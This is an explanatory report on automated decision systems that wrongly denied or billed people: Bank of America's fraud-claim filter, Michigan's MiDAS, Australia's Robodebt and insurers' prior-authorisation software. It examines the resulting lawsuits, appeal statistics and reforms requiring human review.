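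Provisional credit costs banks little in interest. At 5%, giving Marcus the use of $400 from 15 March to 15 April costs about $1.70. False claims cost far more, because a customer can deny a payment he really made, withdraw the provisional credit and abandon the account. If one claimant in twenty did this with $400, the average loss would be $20 per claim. For small sums, a bank may find it cheaper to refund everyone without investigating, which gives honest customers a fast correction but also pays out on false claims.

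For larger sums, the ten-day deadline can instead give a bank a reason to reject doubtful claims quickly, because a bank that rejects a claim within ten business days never has to return the money. The Act tries to prevent this by making the bank prove that the customer authorised a payment. A customer who sues can also win triple damages if the bank rejected the claim without investigating in good faith.

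Those safeguards did not stop Bank of America from wrongly denying fraud claims during the pandemic, when it paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for several states. Fraud was widespread, and many cardholders reported stolen money. In 2020 the bank began using an automated filter that denied claims and froze accounts based on a few simple warning signs. It answered the claims quickly but did not investigate them properly. In July 2022 the CFPB and a second banking regulator fined the bank $225 million and ordered it to compensate the people it had wrongly cut off.

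## False fraud and debt notices in Michigan and Australia

Bank of America's filter cut off people who were receiving unemployment benefits from several states. Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake between 2013 and 2015, when it used software that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a faulty calculation to claim about A$1.76 billion in welfare debts from roughly 433,000 people, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

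In both places people could appeal to a human, and many of those who did won. But people in Michigan appealed few of the wrong decisions, and Australian officials kept using a method that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected. Most corrections came later, when the two governments reopened the cases of people who had never complained.

### How MiDAS decided that someone had cheated

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It could flag a suspicious claim, decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, and collect the penalty. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, according to *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit brought by five claimants.

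The MiDAS software compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the figure down by week, MiDAS divided it by 13 and assumed the claimant had earned that amount every week. If a woman drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS would assign her $100 for each week from January to March, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while claiming. The agency told one claimant, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

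Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional falsehood, which wage records cannot prove. The MiDAS software used a questionnaire to decide whether a claimant had lied. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored a "No". The second was why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. Choosing "I needed the money" or either of two answers blaming someone else for the claim led to a finding of fraud. Four other answers led to a finding of an honest overpayment, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. None of the answers let people say that they had met the conditions for benefits.

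MiDAS also found fraud if the claimant did not reply. Federal investigators examined a sample of the agency's findings of intentional misrepresentation and reported that most were made for this reason.

### Notices that people did not see

People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to reply to the questionnaire, and the rest had 14. Many did not know about it. MiDAS searched six years of records, so it often sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their accounts. They got a generic email asking them to log in, with no mention of a possible fraud case. The agency mailed paper letters to the last known address, even when earlier letters to that address had been returned.

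Even someone who opened the questionnaire might have missed the danger because it did not contain the word "fraud", as a judge pointed out in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. The agency then sent its decision in separate letters, two of which had the same title but different contents and often different case numbers.

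Claimants had 30 days to contest the decision. After that, they had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount if the benefits came to $500 or more, and interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the suit is named, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The agency seized the tax refunds of people who did not pay, then took money from their wages. The state's Auditor General found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to the number on the letter unanswered.

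Contesting the decision in time did not always protect people's money either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman promptly protested a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June, before dealing with his protest. In September it declared its own decision "null and void", and later returned the money.

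### What the state's review found

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August 2015 and began to recheck its findings. In the first batch, it found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from this batch, which consisted of cases the computer had decided. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the total number of flagged cases at 53,633.

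*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

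The 44% should be compared with the 85%. People often use the 93% instead, but that figure comes from a different stage of the review. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The reversals therefore show that the accusation and the penalty were wrong, not that every claimant had been entitled to the benefits.

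Appeals had already settled another 4,955 cases, a contest rate of about 7%. According to Michigan Public (2016), the Auditor General found that 92% of appealed fraud findings were overturned. If that held for all 4,955 cases, appeals cleared about 4,600 of roughly 48,700 wrongful findings, or 9%, and left the rest in place.

### Did the investigators help?

The human check may account for part of the fall in errors from 85% to 44%, but several things weaken the comparison.

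The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so investigators may have received cases with better evidence, or claimants who had replied. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply, whatever the person had done, and such findings were probably more common among the computer's decisions. If they made up half of those 40,195 cases and none of the investigators', reviewers must have reversed 70% of the remaining half to reach 85% overall. Leaving out the missing-reply findings would then shrink the gap between the groups from 41 percentage points to 26.

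The split between the groups is also uncertain. The final report puts 64% of the cases in the computer-only group, but the district court noted an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of all findings might have been fully automated. Staff who took part could apply the same decision rules as the software, and the court could not tell from the label alone how much thought anyone had given a case.

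Michelle Davison's case shows how little human involvement could add. Her file names an employee for every step but one. The questionnaire went to an address in Flint where she was probably no longer living. After a later letter to that address came back, she gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. An examiner found her guilty of fraud in January 2015, and a manager approved the decision. She won a late appeal in 2017.

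Michigan's human involvement was clearly not enough, since 44% of the findings that investigators handled had to be reversed. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reversed 6,872 of these cases by May 2017. The original finding had relied on averaged wages in 72% of them, and new information from the claimant accounted for only 15% of the reversals. Most of the mistakes therefore came from the averaging rule, and the agency could have found them without hearing from any claimant. An investigator who accepted the averages repeated the software's mistake. Experiments that assign cases at random can measure reviewers' contribution more reliably.

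### Goldberg v. Kelly and the Michigan lawsuits

The US Supreme Court had already ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York welfare recipients, that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a hearing before the government stops a person's welfare payments. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, and must be able to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and explain it.

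The Court reasoned that people who live on welfare may have no other income, and that someone searching for food or rent money is badly placed to fight an agency. Because payments continue until the hearing, the rule also provides interim relief, much as provisional credit does for a bank customer. The government has to pay some people who turn out to be ineligible, and it may never recover the money. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that officials would respond by investigating new applicants for longer, so that needy people would have to wait for their first payment.

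In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court narrowed the rule by allowing the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Since then, courts have weighed how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would prevent it, and how much those safeguards would burden the government.

At first the Michigan claimants seemed to have a strong case under *Goldberg*. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit accepted that, if their allegations were true, officials had violated their clearly established right to a hearing before losing benefits or tax refunds. But in 2020 the district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused. The judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but thought the claims differed too much for a single trial. Some people had received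 confusing notices and others none, and only some had been harmed by the averaging of wages.

That left the individual claimants, none of whom had lost benefits they were still receiving. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one for the two remaining state supervisors. *Goldberg* dealt with stopping payments, whereas the agency had tried to recover past payments from these claimants, months or years after offering them a chance to appeal. No court had clearly held such a procedure unlawful, so the supervisors had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they break clearly established law. The majority did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and it agreed that letting a computer program judge people's intentions made no sense.

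The dissenting judge, Alice Batchelder, thought the harm occurred when the agency issued its finding, so the hearing had to come before the finding. The disagreement matters for any system that sends a decision first and takes the money later. In the majority's view, 30 days to appeal counts as an opportunity to be heard before the loss. Batchelder stressed that many people learned of the finding only when the agency seized their money, long after the 30 days had ended.

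Claimants did better in the state courts. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in Bauserman's case that people can claim damages from the state for due-process violations, unless the legislature has provided an adequate remedy or the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third objected that nobody had asked the court to replace its older test, which weighed several factors, and would have refused damages under that test. The case ended in a $20 million settlement, which the University of Michigan (2024) reports would return more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed. The claimants had waited nearly nine years. The agency had already begun refunding $20.8 million after its own review.

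Other litigation changed the agency's procedures sooner. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the agency to stop collecting on the MiDAS findings until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and a new state law barred fraud findings that no human had verified. In a settlement the next month, the agency agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email and to delay collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The pause in collection is probably the most useful of these changes for someone in Bauserman's position, because it protects their tax refund even if the agency works slowly.

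### How Robodebt turned steady averages into debts

Australia's Department of Human Services proposed Robodebt as a way to save money, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget. The department used it to look for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

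Mia Tran, an invented student, works in a café from July to December and earns A$1,000 a fortnight. In January she quits, starts a degree and claims a student benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings and receives the full benefit until the tax year ends in June.

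| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly earnings, July to December | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| Fortnightly earnings, January to June | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$3,900 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The calculation is correct only for someone who earns the same amount all year, and people with steady earnings usually have little reason to claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who gave expert evidence on the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging worked especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not line up.

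### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can establish the facts. A government that claims a debt normally has that burden, so if the department could not show that Mia had earned money in February, she would owe nothing.

Robodebt reversed this in practice. Before the scheme, employees investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the recipient about the mismatch and asked for an explanation, usually online and within 21 days. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the software averaged the annual income and issued a debt. Mia might have to get records from a café that had since closed. With staff no longer checking each case, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

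Missing pay records hurt whichever side has the burden of proof, as Michigan's review shows. When the agency rechecked findings that relied on averaged wages, it reversed them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. The evidence in these files was the same as before, but the missing records now counted against the agency.

Asking recipients first can make sense. They know when they worked, and many have bank statements or payslips at hand, so a letter to them can settle a real mismatch faster than letters to three former employers. That justifies requesting information but not treating silence as proof, particularly when the department could compel an employer to answer and the recipient could not.

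### Why winning an appeal changed so little

Some recipants took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Its members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and each one bound the department only in that case. The department could lose a case, recalculate that person's debt and still send the same letter to thousands of others. It did not appeal these rulings, so no higher body had to decide whether averaging was lawful.

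Correcting individual debts quickly even helped the scheme survive. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. Everyone else with such a debt therefore lost a chance to have the method tested.

Deanna Amato's case did reach a ruling. She learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, the department obtained her payslips and cut the debt from about A$2,750 to A$1.48. In November 2019 the court declared, by consent, that the original demand was not valid, because averaged income could not establish the debt. The government had announced days earlier that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

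In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It knew from its own records whom it had charged, so recipients did not have to apply or prove anything. This systemic correction also reached people who had paid without complaint because they assumed that the government must be right. The judge who approved the first class settlement put the wrongly collected sum at about A$751 million.

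Correcting an error across all cases requires someone who can see all of them and has a reason to act. A tribunal member had neither the records nor the power to do this, and a recipient who won had no reason to continue. The department had the records but also had savings targets to meet. Agencies in both countries checked their methods only when lawsuits and outside investigations forced them to.

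### What Australia paid and what the Royal Commission found

The first class action settlement, approved by the Federal Court in June 2021, gave recipients A$112 million, including legal costs, in place of interest on the money they had lost. The government also agreed not to pursue the remaining invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Newspapers reported A$1.2 billion because they also counted refunds and cancelled debts. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that Justice Bernard Murphy said it should have been "obvious" that many recipients had unstable incomes, but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

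A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began work under the former judge Catherine Holmes in August 2022. Its final report in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The report found that the averaging was inaccurate and did not follow the law on how to calculate income. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes also wrote that fraud in the welfare system was "miniscule", although ministers had long suggested otherwise, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

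Claimants used the commission's evidence to reopen the settlement. They appealed in September 2024, alleging misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knowingly or recklessly went beyond their powers. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, which also allows for legal and administrative costs. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). The judgment's headnote calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

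People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive any of this money. About 125,000 did, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, for an average of A$3,800 each. That is less than a third of the number of people the government had wrongly billed. Some of the others may have had no claim under the new terms, but the contrast with the automatic refunds is still striking. Some form of application may be unavoidable when compensating people for distress, because a database doesn't show how much distress a letter caused, but requiring one again favours people who open their post.

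### Reforms up to December 2026

One of the most useful changes is that, since December 2020, recipients have reported their wages when their employer pays them. The welfare agency fills in much of the report from payroll records that employers send to the tax office every payday, so it no longer has to guess what someone like Mia earned in February. The payroll data can still be wrong, but she can check a figure from last week far more easily than one from six years ago.

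Parliament also replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy, and its president can raise systemic problems with ministers. A ruling against averaging would now be harder to keep from the public, though an agency could still resist changing its practice until a court forced it to.

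The Royal Commission had recommended that people affected by automated government decisions have a clear way to seek a review and be told plainly that software is involved. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework for such decisions in November 2024.

A narrower duty comes into force on 10 December 2026, under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. Government agencies, and businesses that the Act covers, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the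 GDPR, the duty also covers software that only assists an official.

But organisations do not have to tell individuals that software decided their case or publish the formula, and the amendment creates no right to a human review or to a correction by a deadline. Under this rule, Mia could have read that the department used tax records and a computer program to identify overpayments, but she would not have learned that it had divided her café wages by 26.

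## Health insurance refusals and the doctor who must sign them

In Michigan and Australia, software often accused or billed people before any official had properly reviewed their cases. By contrast, American health insurers usually have a doctor or another clinician sign refusals made on medical grounds. Yet older Americans on private Medicare plans win most of the appeals they bring, so it is unclear how much the signature protects them. Several states now require this signature by law as a safeguard against AI.

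### Two ways software refuses care

Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with the diagnosis and supporting records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary under its policies. This can stop useless or overpriced care, but it also lets the insurer save money by refusing care that patients need.

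The conflict is sharpest in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much care that member uses. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, reports that 99% of members need approval for some services, most often costly ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

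One kind of software applies fixed rules. It checks whether the insurer's policy covers the combination of procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's request or bill. If not, the program can add the case to a batch of proposed refusals. Many of the resulting mistakes are data errors, such as a missing code, and the program could recheck the case as soon as the doctor's office corrected the error.

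The other kind uses the records of earlier patients to predict how much care a patient will need. Suppose people of a certain age with a broken hip usually leave a nursing facility after 17 days. A 17-day prediction may be accurate on average but wrong for a woman who also has a lung infection, so somebody has to consider her condition on day 17.

### Cigna's batches

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing refusals in batches without reading the patients' files. It counted more than 300,000 refusals in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 40 doctors over those two months. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* covers the suit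 that followed over Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis").

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says PxDx was designed to speed up approvals. It says the software sent only the claims that did not fit a coverage policy to a medical director, who looked at the codes, the policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. Cigna also points out that ProPublica's article described the software as a cheap way to find claims the company was entitled to refuse. According to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

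Cigna has a reasonable point about simple cases. If a policy covers a test only for people with diabetes and the bill doesn't list diabetes, a doctor may not need long to see the mismatch. But a doctor who sees only the codes cannot tell whether a clerk left out the patient's diabetes. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn such a refusal on appeal if they received the missing information, which leaves the patient or their doctor's office to find the error.

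The California court has narrowed the case. In March 2025 it dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because, according to Cigna's summary of the ruling, nothing in their plans required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs after Cigna disputed that PxDx had handled their claims. Patients evidently find it hard to tell how an insurer reached a refusal.

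Two claims survived. One is that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans in its members' interests. The other relies on a California rule that predates the recent AI laws and requires a licensed physician to decide what is medically necessary. A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Samantha Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff still pursuing the claim under the California rule.

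Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that Cigna have until January 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

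### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate sued in November 2023.

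The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. Reviewers under that pressure have little freedom to disagree with the prediction, whatever their job title.

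UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps staff, families and care providers judge what help a patient may need, and does not make coverage decisions. It asked the court to look first at whether it had used the tool instead of physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The judge refused because splitting the case would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

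The plaintiffs have got this far because their insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge held that federal Medicare law did not bar a claim that UnitedHealth had broken this contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March 2026, requires the company to produce internal documents, including material on how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and how much money it expected to save.

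Over the summer the two sides argued about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members paid too much for insurance that did not work as promised, and they object to UnitedHealth raising a late defence that would protect its approved prices. If damages were based on premiums, the plaintiffs would not have to prove that each refusal was medically wrong. By October the newsletter had found only routine scheduling orders and a new formal answer from the company. The court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

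### How many people appeal and win

KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors contested 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the contested refusals.

The latest figures, for 2025, come from insurers' websites, where a federal rule now makes them publish some of their results. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers six large Medicare Advantage insurers. They refused 12% of ordinary requests and 10% of urgent ones, and overturned 67% of the refusals that were appealed. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the share of refusals appealed in 2025 is not available.

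The rise from 7.7% to 12% probably exaggerates any real change. KFF weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's number of members, while the 2024 figure counts every request equally. UnitedHealth required few approvals per member in 2024 and refused 12.8% of requests, while Elevance required three times as many per member and refused 4.2%. Weighting by members therefore gives insurers like UnitedHealth more influence on the average.

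Insurers decide most requests quickly. Since January 2026 they have had seven days to decide an ordinary Medicare Advantage request, down from 14, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, where waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. In 2025 the median decision took about one day for ordinary requests and half a day for urgent ones. The median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took, and KFF notes that insurers don't have to publish the range.

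Medicare's rules allow a plan 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about future care and 72 hours for an urgent one. If the plan upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

The health department's inspector general examined refusals of nursing-facility care after a hospital stay in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers, which overturned 95% of contested refusals and 97% of those issued by naviHealth. Healthcare Dive reports much lower overturn rates for the two other kinds of care the inspector general reviewed.

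| Medicare Advantage refusals | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | about 33% | 43% | about 14% |
| Long-term care hospital | about 33% | 36% | about 12% |

Overturn rates differ greatly between these kinds of care, but the last column varies much less because patients contest refusals of rehabilitation and long-term hospital care more often.

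### Why 81% is not the error rate

The complaint in the UnitedHealth suit alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% is often reported as an AI's error rate, but it is the share of appeals that succeeded. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate would be 0.18% if all the uncontested refusals were correct and 99.98% if all of them were wrong, and the appeals alone cannot rule out either.

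In the better figures for 2024, patients contested 115 of 1,000 refusals and won 93. If every patient had appealed, insurers might have reversed anywhere from 9% to 98% of the refusals. Patients who appeal are more likely to have a doctor willing to write a letter, a relative with time to make phone calls, and a strong case.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to give way, because any refusal they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF reports the inspector general's suggestion that this may explain why they overturn more refusals than other insurers, whose patients get no automatic outside review. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its contested nursing-facility refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare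 Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, almost everyone who appeals gets the care, so the refusals mainly deny it to patients who don't appeal.

The inspector general estimated the error rate by checking a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. According to HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan. Others had asked for more documents when the records already contained enough information.

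The 13% error rate and the 81% success rate on appeal are hard to reconcile completely. If 130 of every 1,000 refusals in 2024 were wrong, and all 93 successful appeals came from those, then 71% of wrongly refused patients must have appealed, compared with under 3% of everyone else. That difference seems unlikely. Probably either some of the reversals were based on new documents or the error rate has risen since 2019. A new random sample of refusals would help settle this and would be much more informative than another year of appeal figures.

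### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It lets insurers use software to review requests, but only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data, a rule aimed at tools that work like nH Predict.

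Other states have followed with differently worded laws. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, an article on a health technology site, lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone may not refuse care as medically unnecessary. Maryland and Nebraska adopted similar limits in 2025. With California, that makes at least six states with such laws in force by December 2026. The exact number depends on which laws are counted, since some states, like California, already required a physician to make the decision before they passed any law about AI.

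A ban on refusal by AI alone is weaker than a rule that a clinician must decide, because an insurer can satisfy the ban by adding a doctor's signature. California's wording is stronger, but it sets no minimum time for a review. Cigna could argue that its medical directors already complied, since a doctor approved each refusal. The dispute in that case is whether approving a batch of refusals counts as deciding.

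These laws also do not cover many patients. States cannot regulate the plans that large employers fund themselves, which, according to KFF, insure most workers who get insurance through a private employer. Federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California.

Medicare Advantage has a similar rule, under which a physician or another suitable health professional must review a case before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The rule was already in force in June 2024, when insurers issued the nursing-facility refusals of which they later reversed 95% on appeal. It may have prevented other mistakes, but it did not make refusals reliable.

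### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom used prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. The case for some control is strong. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, according to the inspector general's warning cited in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

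Six technology companies use AI to check the requests, and a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal. The companies receive a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS argues that the companies' incentive is to decide correctly the first time, because CMS monitors refusals and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial.

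Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the start of the trial, known as WISeR. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Some doctors may have stopped offering the treatments. In that case, their patients received no refusal that they could appeal or that a clinician had to sign.

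Reports conflict on how quickly requests are answered. The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, which runs the trial in Texas, said that most approved requests get an answer the same day. In Washington, the state university's hospital system reported waits of 15 to 20 days in April, up from one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones before the trial, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, told CBS News that a single injection now took him two trips and ten hours of driving.

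The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the trial's records. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans within three months, over delays, technical failures and poor communication. In June a House of Representatives committee voted to bar funding for the trial (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026). The trial was still running when the first results appeared in October.

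### A better signature or a faster appeal

The Texas figures are the best evidence here that a doctor's review changes outcomes. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. So about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, or 58%, were approved at the later stage. These are early company figures, and some approvals may have followed new documents. Even so, they make it unlikely that reviewing doctors always confirm the software's result.

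The evidence from Cigna and naviHealth suggests the opposite, and the difference probably lies in the reviewers' working conditions. A doctor who has ten minutes with the patient's records can notice errors that aren't visible in a batch of codes. Experiments on automation bias also give reason to doubt quick confirmations. Human reviewers make their own mistakes too. The inspector general found that most of the wrongly refused payments in its 2019 sample happened because employees overlooked something, such as a document, or because the insurer had programmed its system incorrectly.

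Supporters of faster appeals can point to the many patients who wait in a hospital bed they no longer need while appealing a refusal of nursing-facility care. These appeals took about six days, and 17% took ten or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*.

In an example with 1,000 nursing-facility refusals, patients contest 180 and win 171. If insurers answered appeals in one day instead of six, those 171 people would each get their care five days sooner, but the 820 who never appealed would gain nothing. If 13% of the 820, or 107 people, had also been wrongly refused, a careful review before refusal that caught half of all the errors would spare about 85 people an appeal and give about 53 others care they would never have received. A review that only confirmed the software's result would help nobody,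 and faster appeals would then be clearly better.

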